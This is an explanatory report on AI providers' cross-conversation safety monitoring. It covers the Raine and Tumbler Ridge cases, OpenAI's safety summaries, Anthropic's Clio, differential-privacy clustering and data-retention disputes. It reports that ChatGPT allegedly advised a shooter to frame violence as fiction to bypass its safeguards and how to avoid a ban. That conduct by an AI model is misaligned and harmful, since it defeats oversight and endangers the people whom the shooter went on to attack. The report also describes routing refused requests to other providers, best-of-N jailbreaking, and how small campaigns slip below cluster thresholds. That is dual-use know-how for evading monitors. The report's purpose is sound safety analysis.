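### Campaigns that use several providers

Some campaigns use several companies' models. Anthropic describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised their users as entirely human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote messages for more than 4,700 fake personas that talked to at least 25,000 real people. Another company's model suggested replies for paid human workers, and a third model edited profile pictures. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange revealed the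 deception. Anthropic learned more from the developers' documentation and shared its findings with the other AI companies and with Apple and Google.

Splitting work among providers can also hide its purpose. Zhipu used another American company's best model to solve hacking challenges and used Claude mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic says Zhipu had first tried Claude Fable, then moved to models whose safeguards it considered weaker. A service for virologists in countries where Claude is unavailable automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. In such cases, each provider has only part of the record, and the one with the stronger safeguards may see little beyond the refusals.

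Stolen API keys create the opposite problem by mixing an attacker's requests with those of an honest business in one account. This complicates any decision about keeping business customers' records.

Providers do share some information. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to its service after being removed. The tip led Anthropic to an account producing political posts for Kenya in batches of 50, written to look like the views of ordinary citizens. Anthropic also shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Common terms make such exchanges easier. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched Anthropic's cases to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They gave some of the results to Verizon for its 2026 report on data breaches.

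This kind of sharing works best after one provider has identified a suspect. If someone asks three companies two harmless questions each, no company has a reason to alert the others. To find that person, the companies would have to compare the requests of ordinary users, which would disclose their customers' activity to competitors. Indicators also go out of date quickly. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virologists' service in May 2026 and passed its findings to the other AI companies affected, but the operator regained access within days and was soon using subscriptions under new identities.

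## A person at risk across separate conversations

People who are thinking about suicide or about hurting others often don't hide it from a chatbot. Even when the signs are spread across several chats, they usually appear under one login, so the provider doesn't have to work out which accounts belong together. The provider still has to carry some information over from earlier chats and decide what to do about a person it knows only from what they type.

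In May 2026, OpenAI described a method for carrying warning signs from one chat to another. A mass shooting in Canada and a lawsuit over a teenager's death had already raised the question of what the company did with the warning signs it had.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. In the *First Amended Complaint*, his parents' lawyers at Edelson PC describe warning signs that built up over those seven months. By late autumn he was writing about anxiety and thoughts of suicide. The complaint alleges that his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, while messages with self-harm language increased tenfold.

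He mentioned suicide 213 times, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, according to Fortune (2025). Tech Policy Press reports that 181 of these were flagged with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Much of the danger was therefore visible in single messages. Even a monitor that checked each message in isolation could have caught it if OpenAI had acted on the highest scores.

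The events of the last day better fit the definition of a failure across interactions. According to Courthouse News, the parents claim that the final photograph he sent scored 0% for self-harm risk, even though months of earlier conversations made its meaning clear.

ChatGPT could already carry information between chats. The complaint lists ChatGPT's memory for personal details among the features that allegedly made Raine dependent on it. If the allegations are right, ChatGPT stored enough about him to seem like a close friend, but the risk score for the photograph reflected none of that history.

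OpenAI denies that its products cause harm, but in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) it acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations and that its classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is. It also set a goal that the model should still respond appropriately when someone who expressed suicidal intent in one chat later starts another.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

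On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), systems that scan for misuse had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's explanation in a letter to Canada's AI minister. After the automated flag, human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to inform the police. OpenAI closed the user's account but did not contact the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Mother Jones (2026), a magazine whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that a group of employees debated whether to tell the police and that company leaders decided against it.

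Detection worked in June 2025. The flagged activity was extensive and all in one account, and people read it. If anything failed, it was the decision that followed.

OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public. In April, nobody outside the investigation knew how the shooter had used it.

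According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The article did not describe its sources. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) adds that the chatbot reportedly gave tips on avoiding another ban. In November, Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) described another media report of violent conversations in the months before the attack.

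OpenAI had closed the first account eight months before the attack, so conversations from those months were presumably on the second. If the reports are accurate, the second account was not linked to the record of why OpenAI had banned the person. A reviewer who could link the accounts would have seen someone return after a ban and resume the same subject, which is stronger evidence than either account provides alone. The journalist behind the September report was still waiting for OpenAI's answers when Vennavally-Rao (2026) interviewed him for *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*.

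Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack, but it would have added OpenAI's information to the warning signs local police already had. Mother Jones reports that officers had gone to the home in 2023 after the future shooter started a fire, and that police had once taken guns from the house and later returned them. The shooter used other guns in the attack.

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had revised its criteria for referrals "several months ago", and that the company would refer the June account if it discovered the account today. Global News asked exactly when the change took effect and got no answer. The date matters because, if the new criteria were in place before the attack, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March the minister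 asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police. The province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April 2026, and survivors filed 30 more in one week around the start of September, according to a New York Times report that the law firm Edelson reposted. In the new suits, the survivors contend that OpenAI should have told the police when it closed the account.

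### How a safety summary works

Mother Jones reports that the man accused of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University had asked ChatGPT when the student union would be busiest. The question looks ordinary on its own, since anyone hoping to find a quiet table might ask it. It is revealing alongside his earlier conversations, which included suicidal thoughts and questions about what happens to school shooters in court.

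OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes safety summaries, which are short, factual notes about earlier chats that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, which for now means suicide, self-harm or harm to others. They are separate from the memory that ChatGPT uses for personalisation.

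In an invented example, a man tells ChatGPT on Monday that he has hardly slept for a week and that his family would be better off without him. ChatGPT responds supportively and gives him a crisis line number. The safety model then writes a note: "User said his family would be better off without him. Reported a week of poor sleep." The note contains no diagnosis and leaves out the rest of the chat, including the man's complaints about his brother.

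On Thursday, he opens a new chat and asks how to find a new home for his dog quickly. Without the note, ChatGPT would list local shelters and explain how to write an advertisement. Given the note, he could be putting his affairs in order. ChatGPT might still name a shelter that takes dogs at short notice, but it would also ask how he has been since Monday and encourage him to call someone he trusts. If he had asked for a pasta recipe, the note would not have affected the answer. The note expires after a period that OpenAI has not disclosed.

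A provider could instead give the model every earlier chat, but a model can overlook details in a long record, as Azarafrooz found. A two-sentence note is hard to overlook, but the safety model has to choose what to keep before the user asks the next question. If Monday's note had mentioned only the poor sleep, Thursday's question would have looked innocent again. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much earlier context to consider and how long to keep using the note.

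### What the tests measured

OpenAI tested the updates on conversations written to resemble high-risk situations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. Across separate conversations on GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time, this "safe-response performance" improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. Within one long conversation, it improved by 16% for harm to others and by 50% for suicide and self-harm.

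These figures are reported without the earlier version's rate of safe responses. A 52% improvement could be relative, taking that rate from 20% to about 30% or from 60% to about 91%, or it could mean 52 percentage points. Either way, the new rate can't exceed 100%, which limits how high the old rate can have been. If the improvement is relative, the old rate was at most 66%, since 66% times 1.52 is about 100%. The table gives this limit for each test on both readings.

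| Test | Reported improvement | Highest possible old rate, if relative | Highest possible old rate, if in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to others, separate chats | 52% | 66% | 48% |
| Suicide and self-harm, separate chats | 39% | 72% | 61% |
| Suicide and self-harm, one long chat | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Harm to others, one long chat | 16% | 86% | 84% |

On either reading, the earlier version failed at least 28% of the tests about suicide and self-harm in separate chats, and at least 34% of those about harm to others. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use was probably much lower. The new version's failure rate on the tests could be anywhere from almost zero to well over half. Seven months earlier, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that another update cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%. That figure counts failures, while the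 newer ones count successes, so readers can't combine them to calculate ChatGPT's overall improvement.

OpenAI also graded the notes. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality average could still include serious mistakes. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, two thirds of the notes could have had a trivial slip and scored 4, or about one in six could have been entirely wrong and scored 1 while the rest were perfect. The distribution matters more than the average here because a careful answer based on a false note may be worse than an ordinary answer.

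In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes. This is reassuring about the typical user, but it is little evidence about the few whose notes are wrong.

OpenAI has not published how many users have a note, how many of those notes concern people who were never at risk, or how many people at risk have none. Without these numbers, nobody outside the company can calculate recall or a false positive rate. OpenAI also has not said how long it keeps a note or whether the note follows a person to a new account, an obvious question after the Tumbler Ridge case.

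Later evidence fills few of these gaps. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported in October that Common Sense Media had found failures in five key areas. The group judged the whole product, so its findings can't establish how well any one safeguard works. OpenAI has also extended its use of earlier chats. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relies on an OpenAI post of 30 October, reports that ChatGPT is now more cautious with information that someone could misuse when recent chats contain warning signs of violence. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) adds that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. To apply the pause, OpenAI needs to store little more than a count of those endings.

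### When the company tells someone else

A safety summary changes only what ChatGPT writes back. OpenAI has other responses to signs of danger, and most of them involve more people.

| Response | Who decides | Who learns of the concern |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious reply | The model | Nobody outside the chat |
| Alert to a trusted contact | Trained reviewers, after an automated flag | An adult whom the user chose in advance |
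| Alert to a parent | Trained reviewers, after an automated flag | The parent linked to a teenager's account |
| Account ban for violence | Trained reviewers, after an automated flag | The user |
| Referral to police | Reviewers, after a deeper investigation | The police |

OpenAI began offering adults the trusted contact option a week before it described the summaries. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the contact learns from the alert that self-harm came up in a worrying way but sees no chat details, and reviewers try to check each case in under an hour. ChatGPT also warns the user that it may notify the contact.

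Whether OpenAI notifies the police depends on who is in danger. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company commits to notifying them when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Under the revised criteria, a user need not have mentioned a target, a means and a time. Reviewers also look at patterns of behaviour over time, so this decision can also rest on several chats that each look harmless alone.

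In August 2025, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Altman (2025) described an exception for minors in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. If a user under 18 was suicidal, the company would try to reach the user's parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent.

These are a company's own rules. CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa, warns that restricting access to chatbots would not settle what a company must do when its systems detect alarming behaviour. The premier of British Columbia has called for national rules.

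In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the Canadian law professor Geist (2026) opposes a low legal threshold for reporting users to the police. Geist argues that it would encourage companies to watch users more closely and could expose innocent people to police investigations. The duty to report would presumably also extend to email and stored documents, and so to nearly everything people write. Geist would instead require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and yearly totals of their disclosures to the police.

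The threat-assessment specialists who spoke to Mother Jones worry more about people staying silent. They point out that many mass shootings followed a failure to share information, in which a teacher, a relative and a colleague each knew something but nobody put it together. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told the magazine that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and that police have also mishandled genuine reports.

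Some of this disagreement comes from assuming that only the police could receive flagged conversations. CIPPIC mentions talks between the minister and Altman about letting Canadian experts assess them first. A specialist team could check a worrying chat against what a school or clinic knows before an armed officer goes to someone's home. But this would reduce privacy by giving more outsiders access to the conversations.

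OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The company has over 800 million users, so that is fewer than one referral for every four million. Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. The total could reflect restraint, missed cases or both. To judge it, readers would need to know how many accounts reviewers considered and how many referrals the police found justified. OpenAI has promised its first Community Safety Report for early 2027, which could include some of the information Geist asked for.

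Courts may set a standard before legislators do. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly alleging that it claimed its products were safe when they were not. Their examples include failures to discourage violence and suicide. Some of the complaints also accuse OpenAI of collecting too much data, particularly from minors, so the company faces legal pressure to notice more about its users while keeping less data about them.

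### Objections to keeping notes

A mistaken note can affect a user's later chats. Suppose a nurse describes a suicidal patient, and the safety model records the patient's words as the nurse's own. The next week, the nurse asks about safe doses of a sedative and gets a guarded answer and a crisis line number. A stateless monitor could make the same mistake, but the effect would end with the chat. If a note lasted 30 days and the nurse started three chats a day, it could affect 90 chats.

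OpenAI replies that the notes are factual, narrow and temporary, and that ChatGPT uses them only when a serious concern arises. A single mistake also usually does little harm, since the nurse loses a direct answer rather than an account. This defence weakens as more consequences depend on earlier chats, for example if OpenAI pauses a novelist's account after several dark scenes.

OpenAI does not describe any way for users to read or correct the notes about them. Canadian regulators found in 2026 that people had faced obstacles to accessing, correcting and deleting the personal information OpenAI held, according to Daily Sabah's *Canadian probe finds ChatGPT maker OpenAI violated privacy laws*. The investigation concerned earlier models, not safety summaries, and the Privacy Commissioner of Canada noted that OpenAI had since improved its protections. Still, few records are more sensitive than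 a note that someone may be suicidal. Showing users these notes would let them correct errors, but someone planning violence could also use them to learn what the system had detected.

People may also stop confiding in AI. Altman wrote that conversations with AI may become some of the most sensitive records a person has. A user who learns that the system keeps a note of remarks about hopelessness may keep quiet next time, or switch to a service that monitors nothing. That would leave the user without support and the provider unaware of the risk.

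Nobody else learns of a safety summary, and self-harm cases involving adults do not go to the police, so a well-informed user has less to fear than the objection suggests. But a frightened person is unlikely to know the difference between a summary, an alert and a police referral. OpenAI has published no figures on whether people now confide less. It could find out without reading anyone's chats closely, by comparing how often users in similar groups mention distress before and after they learn about the summaries.

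Police and courts may demand whatever a company stores, and they can already obtain whole conversations. The television station WCTV got the Florida State suspect's chats from a state attorney's office, according to Mother Jones. A note about a chat adds little for an investigator while the chat itself exists. It would add more if it remained after the user deleted the chat, and OpenAI has not ruled that out. A note is also easier to misread than a conversation. "User described hurting a colleague" could refer to a threat, a nightmare or a scene in a script, and a lawyer using the note in a custody case would have little reason to mention the harmless possibilities.

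Altman wants conversations with AI to have the kind of legal protection that conversations with a doctor or lawyer have, and OpenAI is lobbying for it. The proposal would allow automated monitoring for threats to life, so a provider could still write notes about the conversations that users would most want to protect. How legislators drafted the exceptions would determine whether a court could demand those notes.

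Keeping the notes for less time would ease all three objections but also limit what they can be used to detect. The signs in the Raine case accumulated over months. A note written in June 2025 and kept for 30 days would have expired about seven months before the attack in Tumbler Ridge.

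## Clio: finding patterns of use without reading conversations

A safety summary covers one person's chats over time, but a provider may also want to know what its users as a whole are doing, including harmful uses that nobody has thought to look for. Its staff can't read millions of messages a day, and most users would not want them to. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this purpose. A language model reads a sample of conversations, and analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them. Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Google has built similar systems with a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

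### From conversations to clusters

Clio begins by extracting several attributes, called facets, from each conversation. A program can compute some of them, such as the number of messages. For others, a small language model answers a question, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions limit the answer to two sentences and rule out names, places and other identifying details. If a woman asks for search-engine keywords for Wick & Flame, a candle shop she is opening in Leeds, the model might write "The user asked for search-engine keywords for a small online shop."

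Clio turns each of these summaries into an embedding of 768 numbers and sorts the embeddings into k clusters using k-means. This method starts with k points as centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. For each cluster, a larger model then reads 50 summaries from inside and 50 from just outside, and writes a title and a short description meant to capture what sets the cluster apart.

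To protect privacy, Clio then discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts, and another model removes clusters whose descriptions still contain private information. Finally, a model arranges the remaining clusters in a hierarchy by proposing broader categories and assigning each cluster to the best fit. An analyst can start from a few dozen categories, such as writing, and work down to thousands of narrow ones. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

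### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had a model write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio placed 94% of them under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, which covered 18 harmful subjects, it placed 84% correctly. The researchers attribute part of the drop to overlapping subjects and to Claude's tendency to avoid writing realistic harmful conversations. Each subject had about 1,000 conversations, so the tests provide little evidence of how well Clio finds a group of only 20 conversations.

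The researchers also checked real data by hand, judging 96% of 200 summaries accurate and finding that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there. These figures apply only to clusters based on topic. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that Claude tends to find a fault in every conversation if a researcher asks for one, and that cluster titles can exaggerate. For example, a correct answer given without hedging may end up in a cluster about "overconfidence". An alarming title is therefore a reason to look further, but it doesn't show how common a harm is.

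A model graded the text for privacy at three stages of Clio's analysis of 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained details that could identify a person or a small group, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The grading model was correct on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

Those tests measured accidental leaks. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a deliberate attack on a local copy of Clio and recovered medical details from up to 65% of invented target chats. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter limits on access.

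The question became more pressing in August 2026, when Anthropic published cluster descriptions from studies by research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Before publishing them, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify people from the data. They identified no users, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. Anthropic considers attacks like theirs possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain. The audit is good evidence that an outsider can't easily identify people from the published descriptions, but it doesn't show what a better-placed attacker could do.

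### A spam network made of ordinary requests

In late September 2024, Clio found a large cluster of conversations in one sample, according to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a post that accompanied the paper. Many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords about the same topic, but no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated, concluded that the accounts formed an automated network producing spam, and removed them.

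The candle seller's request could have ended up in the same cluster. Similar requests gave investigators a reason to look, but they needed evidence about the accounts to tell a network from unrelated shopkeepers. Because Clio groups requests by meaning, it can find a campaign that varies its wording enough to escape a search for repeated phrases, though only afterwards. Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many accounts were in the network or how many harmless users shared its cluster.

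### Why small groups disappear

Minimum cluster sizes protect people whose conversations are unusual. If only three people in a sample discussed a rare disease, a description of their cluster could expose them to anyone who knew one of them. But minimum sizes may also hide a serious campaign that involves only a few accounts. With a minimum of 50 accounts, for example, the Iranian malware developer with 16 accounts and the person in Bangladesh who produced fake news from 29 would fall below the threshold, while Zhipu's network of 273 would pass.

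A small campaign can also go unnoticed inside a large cluster. If a million conversations form 5,000 clusters, the average cluster holds 200, so 20 conversations from a campaign may end up among 180 harmless ones. The model that describes the cluster is instructed to reflect most of the summaries it reads, so the description may leave out the campaign. Sampling removes more of the evidence, since a sample of one conversation in ten would contain only about two of the campaign's 20.

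Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, even if extremely harmful. They also keep the number of clusters secret, because an attacker could use it to work out how much activity would go unnoticed. Detection therefore depends partly on secrecy, whereas Anthropic's privacy audit assumed an attacker who knew how the whole method worked.

Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially in future research studies. The higher minimum will protect people better, but it will also hide larger campaigns from anyone who sees only the research results.

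Even a high minimum group size does not guarantee privacy. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations sorted by user frustration. If a study publishes that 70% were "low" and 29% were "medium", a reader can work out that the remaining conversation was "high", even though the study withheld that category for being too small. One person's conversation can also determine whether a cluster's description appears at all, as when a cluster needs 50 accounts and has 49.

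### Differential privacy

Differential privacy removes that edge by adding random noise, so that no one person's data can change the probability of any result by much. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. A system M is differentially private if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

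The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can affect the result, and smaller values give stronger privacy. δ (delta) allows for a tiny probability that this limit fails, and is zero in the example below. A "record" can be one conversation or everything from one user, and this choice greatly affects how strong the privacy protection is.

To protect a count, the system adds a random positive or negative number before publishing it. With ε = 0.1, the average size of that number is about 10. A reader who sees a count of 57 can't tell whether the true count is 56 or 57, and even a difference of five people is hard to detect.

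Now suppose a provider protects each user with ε = 0.1 and builds an alarm that relies only on the protected output. Without a certain campaign, the alarm sounds 1% of the time. The campaign has five accounts. Adding the first can multiply the probability of an alarm by at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. Adding the second can multiply the new probability by the same factor, and so on. With all five, the probability is at most

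1% × (e^0.1)⁵ = 1% × e^0.5 ≈ 1.65%

So if an alarm sounds 1% of the time without the five accounts, it sounds at most 1.65% of the time with them, and misses the campaign more than 98% of the time. A better language model can't improve on this, because the limit applies to anything a program or person can work out from the protected output. The limit loosens quickly as a campaign grows.

| Accounts in the campaign | Largest possible factor | Highest possible chance of an alarm |
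|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.65% |
| 20 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 45 | 90 | 90% |

These are upper limits, and a real alarm could perform much worse. Under differential privacy, an alarm could still detect a network of hundreds or thousands of accounts, such as those that copied Claude's answers. It couldn't reliably detect five accounts, because differential privacy protects them equally whether they belong to five strangers or one spammer.

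### Urania and its loss of detail

By 2025, researchers had used Clio to study economic tasks in more than four million Claude conversations. Clio's privacy protection depended on models following instructions, and Liu and colleagues pointed out that this protection might not carry over to later models. Their alternative, Urania, adds noise at several stages, and *SHIP* (2026) classes it as a differentially private version of Clio.

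Urania finds cluster centres with a noisy form of k-means, adds noise to the cluster sizes, and skips clusters that appear too small. A model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each cluster's description from the most frequent keywords alone. This model never reads a conversation or a summary of one, so it has no private details to leak.

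Liu and colleagues compared the results with those of a simplified, unprotected Clio on a public set of chatbot conversations. The total ε in this comparison is the sum of the values for clustering, keyword counts, cluster sizes and the keyword list.

| Researchers' label | Total ε | Share of topics preserved |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | 90.7% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72.3% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46.1% |
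| Medium privacy | 8 | 27.1% |
| High privacy | 5 | 7.8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to 300 at the strictest. Even the "high privacy" setting gives weak protection compared with the example of the five accounts. With ε = 5, one conversation could multiply the probability of a result by up to e⁵, or about 148.

Language models that compared the two systems' summaries of the same conversations preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. But when a model graded each system's summaries separately, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Comparing two summaries also doesn't measure how many topics have disappeared.

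Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues at Google (2026), several of whom had worked on Urania, tried to reduce this loss in *CALLIOPE* by replacing embeddings with keywords throughout. Their system, Calliope, publishes only keywords whose noisy counts pass a threshold. A model uses these keywords to propose topics, then divides each topic into narrower ones. Under strict privacy, fewer keywords pass the threshold and the topics become broader, whereas Urania's clusters become partly random. Calliope did better than Urania on most measures at ε values from 0.1 to 10, but it cost about $175 on the largest test dataset, compared with $40 for Urania.

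Large samples help too, because the noise needed to hide one conversation doesn't grow with the number of conversations. Noise that would hide a cluster of ten conversations barely changes a cluster of thousands. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making or editing images, with a total ε of at most 0.04. They found roughly 800 clusters, including one about making people look bald, without viewing any user's prompt or picture. However, the noise prevented precise comparisons of how wordy prompts were in different categories. The researchers also removed clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, which would hide many small campaigns even without the noise.

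All these guarantees protect single conversations. A person with 25 conversations in the Gemini study could change the probability of a result by a factor of e^(25 × 0.04), or about 2.7, compared with 1.04 for a single conversation. Liu and colleagues leave protection for a user's whole history to future work, as do Cohen and colleagues. Such protection would be fairer to frequent users, but it would also hide a spammer who sends hundreds of requests from each account.

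### Tracing a cluster to accounts

Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* tells users that Clio leaves out private details when the company uses it for research or to study its products in aggregate. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final check for private information, and authorised staff can trace a cluster to the accounts in it. Under the research rules, investigators could miss a small campaign, and they couldn't remove the accounts behind a large one.

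Staff can also narrow the data before clustering it, which makes small groups easier to see. Before the 2024 US elections, a model picked out conversations about American politics and voting, and Clio clustered only those. Many clusters were harmless, such as requests to explain the political system. Staff examined suspicious ones with further Clio runs and limited manual review. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibit.

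Only a small number of Anthropic staff can see the results of safety runs, and those who open conversations do so in a secure environment. Anthropic limits how long it keeps the data and doesn't let analysts sort conversations by location. It doesn't automatically ban accounts for appearing in a cluster. If 3% of the conversations in a cluster of 1,000 accounts don't belong there, automatic bans would remove about 30 people who never raised the topic, as well as anyone who made the same request for an honest reason.

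Clio can also protect users from mistakes by other monitoring systems. Tamkin and colleagues compared Clio's clusters with the decisions of Anthropic's existing safety classifiers and found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers who wanted help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players who discussed their characters' combat scores.

Outsiders have few ways to judge whether the internal checks work. The privacy threat model that Anthropic gave to the Imperial College specialists covers data it shares with researchers but excludes its own internal use, where staff can read the conversations. If Anthropic published how many conversations staff opened each year, and how many of the accounts had done nothing wrong, outsiders could assess this access more easily without anyone's chats being exposed.

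Clio's safety runs also miss some usage, whatever the cluster size. They include some traffic from business customers who use Anthropic's API, but exclude traffic from trusted organisations with zero data retention agreements.

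## The 2026 dispute over keeping business customers' conversations

Clio's safety runs leave out trusted organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), an AI provider's promise not to store a customer's prompts and replies after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms want ZDR because their staff put confidential material into prompts. But a provider that deletes each exchange can't compare it with later ones, so its monitor has to judge each exchange on its own. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering ZDR on its most capable models. By late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both moved to an arrangement in which the customer stores the conversations and the provider's software searches them for signs of misuse.

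### What ZDR covers

OpenAI distinguishes the logs it keeps to detect abuse from the data a feature needs to work, such as a saved conversation. By default, it keeps abuse logs for up to 30 days. Zero Data Retention (ZDR) leaves prompts and replies out of those logs and overrides settings that would store replies for later use. Customers need OpenAI's approval to get ZDR, and they become responsible for making their own users follow OpenAI's policies.

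Some features can't work under zero data retention (ZDR). Only 13 of the 28 API functions in OpenAI's documentation are eligible for it. The function for running agents is not eligible and keeps data until the customer deletes it. Even eligible functions may store data briefly. OpenAI keeps the reply to a background request on disk for about ten minutes, and cached computations can stay on a GPU machine for up to 24 hours. Anthropic makes a similar exception for caching and temporarily keeps hashes of prompts. If an agent calls an outside tool server, that server's owner sets the rules for the data the agent sends.

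CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" also covers metadata, telemetry and safety signals. OpenAI's documentation, for example, treats a classifier's output as metadata derived from customer content, while zero data retention excludes the content itself from storage. A score marking a hospital's request as possible weapons research could therefore be kept even though the request is not.

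### The 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* took effect. It covered Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share an underlying model, and any later models that Anthropic judged similarly capable. To use these models, customers had to let Anthropic or its cloud partners keep prompts and replies for 30 days. They could keep zero data retention (ZDR) for other models by turning on retention only where they needed it. Consumer accounts did not change, since Anthropic already kept their conversations.

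Anthropic argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its examples included espionage, data extortion and best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps resubmitting a prompt with small changes until one version gets past the model's safeguards. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a later case from Anthropic's files, an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

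How much data a monitor must keep, and for how long, depends on the attack. A program can send hundreds of variations of a prompt within minutes, and because they resemble each other, a monitor could catch them by storing embeddings for a short time. Espionage is slower. Anthropic needed ten days to map the 2025 campaign after detecting it, and one of the copying campaigns it attributed to Alibaba lasted 45 days, longer than the new retention period. The main reasons to store complete text for a month are therefore to detect slow campaigns and to let investigators read earlier conversations after an alert.

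By default, no Anthropic staff could read the stored text. If an automated system flagged a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they could not alter recorded each time they did. Anthropic automatically deleted the data after 30 days unless a safety system had flagged it or the law required keeping it. Eligible customers could add their own encryption keys and receive records of access.

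OpenAI already logged its ordinary API customers' content for up to 30 days, so this change was not extreme by industry standards. But a company that had built its contracts around zero data retention (ZDR) could not simply accept it.

### Why regulated firms objected

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports what the company heard from more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. Most understood why keeping conversations helped security, and many already monitored their own staff for insider threats. They had difficulty with Anthropic holding the data. A bank that lets a new supplier store confidential information may have to notify all its customers, rewrite contracts and check that the supplier meets its rules for storage and auditing.

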